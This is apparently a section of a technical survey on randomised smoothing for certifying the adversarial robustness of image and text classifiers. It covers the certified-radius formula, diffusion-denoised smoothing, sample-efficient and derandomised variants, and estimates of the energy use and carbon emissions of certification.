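Randomised smoothing can certify large pretrained networks without analysing their weights, because it only runs the network many times on noisy copies of the input. The best ImageNet classifiers certified this way classify around 80% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 57% for LipNeXt. However, one certificate commonly takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes and holds only with high probability. It covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not the network's answer on a single image.

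### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius that such a vote can guarantee. Take any base classifier f and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that f chooses most often on the noisy copies. If f chooses that class with probability p, and p is above ½, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 radius of

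R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The program first classifies 100 noisy copies to find the likely top class, say "cat". It then classifies 100,000 new copies, and f labels 90,000 of them "cat". Since p could be slightly below 0.9, the program computes a lower limit with 99.9% confidence, which here is 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so the certified radius is 0.63. If the lower limit were ½ or less, the program would abstain.

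The formula follows from a worst-case argument. An attack of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, but the old and new clouds overlap, so "cat" can lose only some of its votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that the votes fall fastest if f separates the classes by a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. The share of votes for "cat" is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, an attack of length 0.3 could lower the share from 89.7% to about 75%, and one of length 0.63 could lower it to 50%. The share cannot fall faster for any other base classifier with the same p.

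The formula uses only p and σ, so the method works with any architecture. Softmax and layer normalisation are hard to relax, but the program never has to bound them. The averaging limits sensitivity, so Φ⁻¹ of the vote share can't change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. Lipschitz networks get a comparable limit from constraints on their weights.

### The cost moves from training to use

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. This adds almost no computation, so a training step still takes about T, but certification is much slower. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, it took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on a 110-layer residual network and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on ResNet-50, both on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet photographs. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues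 calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying 50,000 at this speed would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

The CIFAR-10 time is in the same range as the average for a complete verifier at a perturbation radius of 2/255 in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, but smoothing takes the same number of passes for every image.

More samples increase the radius only slowly. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which is less than 1. The table shows the resulting upper limit on the radius, with times scaled from the 110 seconds for ImageNet.

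| Noisy copies | Largest provable radius | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 18 minutes |

Using 100,000 copies instead of 10,000 takes ten times as long and raises the limit by 19%. The limit also grows in proportion to σ, but a larger σ adds noise that hides more of the image.

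### Certifying pretrained classifiers

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the need to train the classifier on noise. A second network, the denoiser, cleans each noisy copy of the input before it goes to the classifier. The certificate is still valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and they learn to do so from training images of the form

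√a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a depends on the noise level. Smoothing instead adds noise to an image at full strength. To convert one form into the other, the program picks the level at which (1 − a)/a equals σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √a. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8 and √a is about 0.89.

When generating a picture, a diffusion model removes noise over hundreds of steps or more. Carlini and colleagues run it only once per noisy copy. This saves much computation and gave better accuracy than the standard step-by-step process, which tends to add details that were not in the original. A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise (σ = 1), it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

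For ImageNet, the smoothed classifier combined a pretrained diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier with 305 million, without further training. Its certified accuracy was 71.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, against 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 1, its certified accuracy was 54.3% and its standard accuracy was 77.1%. LipNeXt's largest network, trained for the same radius, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a standard accuracy of 41.0%. Part of this lead may come from the classifier's pretraining data, which included images outside ImageNet.

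For each ImageNet certificate, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 passes through both models. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, in batches of 32. One certificate therefore takes more than four hours if that is the time per noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time per batch. On CIFAR-10 they processed 825 copies per second, so certifying the full test set with 100,000 copies per image would take about 340 GPU-hours for each noise level.

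### ImageNet results since 2022

Denoising introduces errors that can make a classifier trained on clean photographs mislabel the image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on denoised images that it is more likely to mislabel. They produce these images by adjusting the added noise with a gradient step before denoising. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

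| Method | Images tested | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Same method, classifier trained on denoised images | 100 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last two rows come from the same experiment and use a smaller classifier, with 87 million parameters. With only 100 photographs, a result of 74% has a standard error of more than four points, so the new method's six-point lead at radius 0.5 is weak evidence. The new method also led at every other radius, but on the same photographs.

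A fixed noise level means trading accuracy against certified radius. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, σ = 0.25 gave the highest standard accuracy, 82.8%, but certified nothing at radius 1. With σ = 1, standard accuracy fell to 60.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose σ for each image. The choice must stay the same throughout the certified region, so the method also smooths the second network and certifies its choice by a separate vote. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

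The adaptive method took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing on the same card. It beat an earlier adaptive method at most radii. On ImageNet, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at radii of 0.5 (64.4% against 60.6%), 1.0 and 1.5. The adaptive method is mainly useful for someone who wants one system to cover both small and large radii.

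### Using fewer samples

For many images, most of the 100,000 copies add little to the certified radius. If the earlier example had used only 1,000 copies and 900 had voted "cat", the radius would have been about 0.56 instead of 0.63. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) find in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%.

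If the question is only whether an image is robust at one given radius, the program can often stop early. Each time it checks the votes, though, there is another chance of a wrong answer by luck, so Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, divides the permitted error among the checks. In one version, the program checks after 2, 4, 8 and so on copies, with an error probability of 0.001/(k(k + 1)) allowed at the kth check, after 2^k copies. These probabilities add up to at most 0.001 however long the sampling continues.

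Park and colleagues tested cautious versions of both ideas on CIFAR-10. The version based on Seferis and colleagues' work used an average of 5,883 copies instead of 10,000, and the version inspired by Voráček used 7,281.

RRISE replaces the repeated votes of randomised smoothing with a single forward pass. It records the votes for every training image once, then trains a copy of the classifier to predict the vote shares from the clean image. Because the predictions can be too high, RRISE compares them with real votes on separate images to choose a correction c. If the predicted share of the top class is q, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − c). On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.26% of the test images at some radius above zero, compared with 70.88% using 10,000 votes. The computation saved exceeds that spent on preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

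RRISE's guarantee is much weaker, though. In the main results, the radius may be too large for up to 25% of inputs, whereas the usual limit is 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the ones used to choose c, but an attacker need not use such inputs. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the network that predicts the votes could still give a different answer on an attacked image.

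### Smoothing for text

A program can't add Gaussian noise directly to words, but it can delete some of them at random, classify many of the shortened copies and take a majority vote. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion to certify a classifier against changes within a limited edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another.

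A simplified argument shows why this works. Suppose the program deletes each word with probability d, and an attacker replaces k words. With probability d^k, a copy has lost all k of those positions, and it then looks the same whether or not the attack took place. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − d^k of the votes, and the original class keeps its majority if

p > 1.5 − d^k

An insertion or deletion can shift the vote no more than a replacement can. With d = 0.9, a vote share above 77.1% certifies the prediction against any three edits, and one above 96.9% certifies it against any six. Even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify it against seven.

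Deleting 90% of a ten-word sentence leaves one word on average, which is rarely enough to classify the sentence. *AdaptDel* therefore lets the deletion rate depend on the input. This complicates the proof, because an attack that changes the words can also change the rate.

The base classifier can be a large language model, but smoothing protects only a choice between fixed labels, such as "medical query" or "other", and only against a few edits. The guarantee does not cover a paraphrase that changes most of the words. Two long free-form answers rarely match word for word, so such answers would first have to be sorted into classes.

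### Objections and replies

A 99.9% guarantee isn't a proof, and if a program certifies 10,000 images at that level, up to ten radii could be expected to be too large. But this risk is easy to reduce. In the cat example, lowering the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by less than 1%, with no extra samples.

The certificate doesn't apply to the original network, so the owner has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which is slower and usually less accurate. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has a standard accuracy of 88.6% on its own and 82.8% after smoothing with the least noise.

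Answering takes far fewer copies than certifying, because the program only has to identify the winner. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per photograph but abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified region. The owner can guard against this by certifying a smaller radius. In the cat example, "cat" keeps at least 60% of the votes within a radius of 0.51, and with that share the program rarely abstains when it uses 1,000 copies.

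A given ℓ2 radius guarantees less against per-pixel changes as images get larger. On a 224 by 224 photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255. Cohen and colleagues proved that better analysis of the same votes can't improve this, because for any attack longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote share would give a different answer. They argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's height and width allows roughly twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius then stays about the same.

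On CIFAR-10, smoothing can be competitive at small ℓ∞ radii. Carlini and colleagues' best classifier, which they trained further on denoised images, has a certified accuracy of 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. This roughly matches the certified accuracy of the seven-layer ReLU network in the 2026 competition at 2/255, and the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy of 91.2% is almost eight points higher. Smoothing does much worse at 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' adaptive method certified 8.83% at 1.75, compared with SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255.

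### Derandomised smoothing

For some kinds of perturbation, a program can run through every possible case of the noise instead of sampling, which makes the certificate exact. Levine and Feizi published such a method in 2021 for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, and extended it in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (2022).

The 2021 method divides the range of pixel values into bins of width w, starting from a random offset, and gives the classifier only the bin each pixel's value falls into. Two values that differ by 0.02 land in different bins with probability 0.02/w. An attack with a total ℓ1 change of s therefore changes the classifier's input in at most a share s/w of cases. If the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, each average score changes by at most s/w, so a margin m certifies an ℓ1 radius of mw/2.

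An 8-bit image with w = 1 has only 255 possible offsets per pixel. The argument doesn't require the pixels' offsets to be independent, so the program can shift all the offsets together and cover every case in 255 passes. Wider bins increase the radius but take more passes and hide more of the image.

Levine and Feizi's 2022 extension mixes different bin widths and covers distances such as ℓ½, the square of the sum of the square roots of the changes. These distances penalise many small changes more heavily than a few large ones. The certificates take at most 18,000 passes, compared with the usual 100,000. On ImageNet, one classifier certified many photographs at an ℓ½ radius of nearly 80 while keeping a standard accuracy above 50%. A certificate with a radius of 80 holds even if an attacker completely changes 8 of an image's 150,528 values, or changes 142 of them by one brightness level.

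The method doesn't extend to the ℓ2 norm, and in 2022 Levine and Feizi called deterministic ℓ2 certificates at ImageNet scale an open problem. Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt now provide these certificates.

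## Energy use and carbon emissions

Certifying neural networks currently takes little electricity by AI standards, mainly because the networks being certified are small. Training and certifying one of the best CIFAR-10 classifiers uses very roughly 30 kilowatt-hours, an estimate based on computing times, while the largest language-model training runs use more than 200 million kilowatt-hours. Researchers have measured the energy use and emissions of adversarial training, but there seem to be no published measurements for certified training or verification.

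### The environmental objection

In the impact section of their 2022 paper, Levine and Feizi call the sampling in randomised smoothing "computationally expensive and thus environmentally impactful", because every noisy copy of an input needs its own forward pass. They conclude that replacing random sampling with exact methods can benefit the environment. Their own method needs at least 82% fewer passes per certificate than usual.

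The study did not measure energy use, but on the same network and hardware, it should fall roughly in line with the number of passes. However, anyone who needs an ℓ2 guarantee can't switch to the study's method to save electricity.

Researchers have complained about the computing time of certified training and complete verification rather than the emissions. Kaulen and colleagues warn that fair comparisons may now be possible only for groups with large computing clusters. In their impact statement, they anticipate no negative ethical implications and don't mention energy.

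### Measurements of adversarial training

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked whether more computation could solve the problem of adversarial attacks, and how that would affect emissions. Training 320 networks on CIFAR-10 took them more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The networks had between 36 and 266 million parameters. The researchers varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, trained for 100 or 400 epochs, and added a million generated images to some training sets.

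GPU power draw was sampled repeatedly during training, and the average was multiplied by the training time and the number of GPUs, then by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other data-centre overheads. Each kWh was assumed to cause emissions equivalent to 566.3 grams of carbon dioxide (CO₂).

They then divided the range of computation into 19 bins, took the most robust network in each, and fitted two power laws:

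accuracy under attack ∝ computation^0.01

emissions ∝ computation^0.95

Ten times the computation therefore multiplies emissions by 8.9 but accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise accuracy from 58% to about 59.3%. Going from 59% to 60% takes about five times the computation. This factor is very uncertain, because an exponent that rounds to 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which gives factors between 3 and 29.

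The law for emissions is unsurprising, since more arithmetic on similar hardware uses more electricity. The law for accuracy is more informative, but it may be too pessimistic. When Debenedetti and colleagues copied the settings of a published network with 63.58% accuracy under attack, theirs reached only 59.92%, and they couldn't explain the difference. They also found that accuracy rose faster with computation when the training data included generated images.

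For *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*, Bond and Lingg (2022), at General Motors, trained about 600 networks to find lane markings in road images. A 100-epoch run took 9 hours with standard training and 20 to 23 hours with their two forms of adversarial training. The whole project used 7,037 GPU-hours for training and validation, mostly for adversarially trained networks. They used an online calculator to estimate emissions of 1,050 kg of CO₂, which corresponds to about 2,100 kWh at 300 watts (W) per GPU.

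Testing the best networks added only 12.67 kg of carbon emissions. The tests included a robustness check based on randomised smoothing, so this may be the closest published figure for the emissions from certification. But the check used 160 noisy copies of each image, while certification usually uses 100,000, which is 625 times as many.

*Towards Sustainable SecureML* (Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj, 2024) provides a third, less reliable set of figures. It compares an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one on a processor without a GPU, using the CodeCarbon program to track energy use. It reports that emissions were 13% to 47% higher for the adversarially trained network at equal attack strength, and that emissions rise as attacks get stronger.

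The rise with attack strength looks like a measurement error. One of the two attacks takes a single step whatever its strength, so a stronger version shouldn't take longer. But as the attack strength ε went from 0.1 to 0.5, the times for the ordinary network were 26, 42, 58, 75 and 92 seconds, increasing by 16 or 17 seconds each time, as they would if the timer kept running from one attack to the next. The ordinary network had no adversarial training, so these times probably reflect attacks and tests rather than training. The 13% to 47% difference is therefore weak evidence about the energy that robust training needs.

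Hasan and colleagues also propose an index that divides the relative increase in emissions by the relative increase in accuracy under attack. The index fails when the ordinary network's accuracy is zero. In one such case the robust network scored 2%, which is an infinite relative improvement, so the index should be zero, the best possible value. They list it as infinite, the worst.

Even the better energy measurements don't apply directly to certification. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) can use less energy per step than adversarial training, but verification can use several times as much energy as training.

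Nor does the 0.01 exponent apply to certified accuracy, which responds quite differently to extra width in Lipschitz networks and in ReLU networks.

### Estimates for certified networks

Without meter readings, the simplest estimate of energy use is GPU time multiplied by the card's maximum rated power, which is 400 W for an A100, 700 W for an H100 and about 250 W for an RTX 2080 Ti. By this estimate, at 400 W, the CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained for ε = 2/255 took 3 kWh to train and 29 kWh to certify.

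The table converts electricity into emissions at 367 grams of CO₂ per kWh. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a paper on scheduling work across data centres, gives this figure for a site in North America. All the energy figures are estimates for the GPUs alone.

| Task | GPU-hours | Electricity | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10 at 2/255: training | 7.4 | 3 kWh | 1.1 kg |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10 at 2/255: certifying 10,000 images | 73 | 29 kWh | 11 kg |
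| AD-CERT, TinyImageNet at 1/255: training | 25 | 10 kWh | 3.7 kg |
| AD-CERT, TinyImageNet at 1/255: certifying 10,000 images | 43 | 17 kWh | 6.3 kg |
| Smoothed DeepPoly, 1.25 million parameters: training | 700 | 280 kWh | 100 kg |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters: one training epoch | 2.4 | 1.7 kWh | 0.6 kg |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters: 400 epochs | 950 | 660 kWh | 240 kg |
| Randomised smoothing: one ImageNet certificate | 0.03 | 0.008 kWh | 3 g |
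| Randomised smoothing: 50,000 ImageNet certificates | 1,500 | 380 kWh | 140 kg |
| Tuning and verification by Kaulen and colleagues | 24,700 | 17,000 kWh | 6.3 tonnes |

Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network together emit about 12 kg of CO₂, equivalent to driving an average petrol car 47 km by Bond and Lingg's conversion. Actual emissions are probably lower, because Melis and colleagues used a partition with three sevenths of an A100's computing units. Counting only that share of the card's power reduces the total energy use from 32 to 14 kWh.

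The smoothing figures are based on the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed to certify each photograph in 2019. Newer graphics cards do more computation per kWh, so a certificate today should take less energy.

Research uses far more energy than training and certifying any single network. The last row covers Kaulen and colleagues' main benchmarks and their experiments on MNIST and other architectures, and assumes that every hour of computing used one H100. The 17,000 kWh they used could train and certify more than 500 networks like the one for CIFAR-10. On the same assumption, the shorter time limit they tested on CIFAR-10 saves about 1,700 kWh for two of their methods at one radius, and is probably the easiest way to save energy in this kind of research.

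### What the estimates leave out

GPU energy for a final run is only part of a project's footprint. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues at Amazon collected figures on the rest in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (2026), a paper on how to divide the emissions from training a large model among the requests it later serves.

Much of the missing energy goes to idle and shared equipment. When researchers trained the language model BLOOM, the GPUs' active power made up only 54.5% of total consumption, while idle servers accounted for 32% and shared infrastructure for 13.5%. Cooling can add more. The factor of 1.58 used by Debenedetti and colleagues was the global average for data centres in 2018.

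Failed runs, tuning and early experiments can emit more carbon than the final training run. The final run caused 37% of the BLOOM project's emissions, about half for the language model OLMo, and only 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. To estimate a project's total emissions, Bashir and colleagues suggest multiplying those of the final run by 2 to 3 for a familiar architecture and by up to 25 for a new one.

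Smaller projects show the same pattern. *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision* (2024) lists 70 kWh for the reported runs of its ordinary CIFAR-10 experiments, and 117 kWh with tests, debugging and set-up included. The 70 kWh figure is more than twice the estimate for training and certifying the AD-CERT network, but it covers a whole set of experiments.

Bashir and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturing the hardware adds another 20% to 30% to lifetime emissions. The emissions estimate for AD-CERT also omits training the teacher network.

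A deliberately high estimate for AD-CERT could include BLOOM's overheads, the cooling factor of 1.58 and a threefold multiplier for development. This would raise the total from 32 to about 280 kWh, and emissions to about 100 kg, excluding manufacturing. The estimate probably counts some overheads twice. The threefold multiplier may also be too high for Melis and colleagues' project, since they did little tuning, but it would be far too low for a project with a search as large as Kaulen and colleagues'.

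The location of the computers can change emissions by a factor of ten without changing energy use. BLOOM was trained in France on electricity that emitted 57 grams of CO₂ per kWh. At that rate, the 32 kWh would cause 1.8 kg of emissions. At the 566.3 grams per kWh that Debenedetti and colleagues assumed, it would cause 18 kg. Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend reporting energy and emissions separately.

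### Large models and repeated certificates

Certification is clearly a minor source of emissions at present. BLOOM's final training run used just under 500 megawatt-hours (MWh, or 1,000 kWh each), perhaps 30 times as much energy as all of Kaulen and colleagues' experiments combined. Bashir and colleagues cite more than 200,000 MWh for the largest reported training runs, which is 6 million times the estimate for training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network and 300,000 times the estimate for training LipNeXt.

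Critics can argue that the totals are small because the networks are small, and that the multipliers would matter at a larger scale. IBP would double the energy of a 200,000 MWh training run, adding about 73,000 tonnes of CO₂ at 367 grams per kWh. Full CROWN bounds would multiply the energy by thousands or more. Nobody has a reason to attempt such a run yet, because interval bounds on so large a network would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything.

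Randomised smoothing is a more realistic concern, since it already works on large pretrained classifiers. At 2019 speeds, certifying a million photographs takes about 7.6 MWh, whereas running a single forward pass on each takes less than 0.1 kWh in total. A service that certified a billion photographs a day would use 200,000 MWh in under a month. It could save energy by using fewer noisy copies of each photograph, or by certifying only the inputs where an attack would do serious harm.

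Defenders can also argue that one certified model may serve many users. Bashir and colleagues describe the basic calculation:

emissions per request = total training emissions / total lifetime requests

Spreading the energy over many uses helps most with Lipschitz networks, where nearly all the extra energy goes into training. Over a million photographs, LipNeXt's 660 kWh comes to 0.66 watt-hours each. A developer who certifies a test set once to estimate a classifier's robustness benefits in the same way, because the 29 kWh for CIFAR-10 stays the same however many people use the classifier. Users who need a complete verifier or randomised smoothing to certify every new input don't benefit, because each certificate takes additional energy. At the AD-CERT rate of 2.9 watt-hours per image, certifying about 1,000 images takes as much energy as training the network.

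The number of uses also depends on how long the model stays in use. Bashir and colleagues note that a developer may replace a model within weeks or keep it for years. Each replacement has new weights, so the old certificates don't apply to it. Retraining a network the size of AD-CERT's every month, and certifying its test set each time, would take only about 380 kWh a year.

If every answer needs an ℓ2 certificate, LipNeXt would use less total energy than randomised smoothing after about 87,000 photographs, even without counting the energy to train the smoothed classifier, but its certified accuracy is lower.
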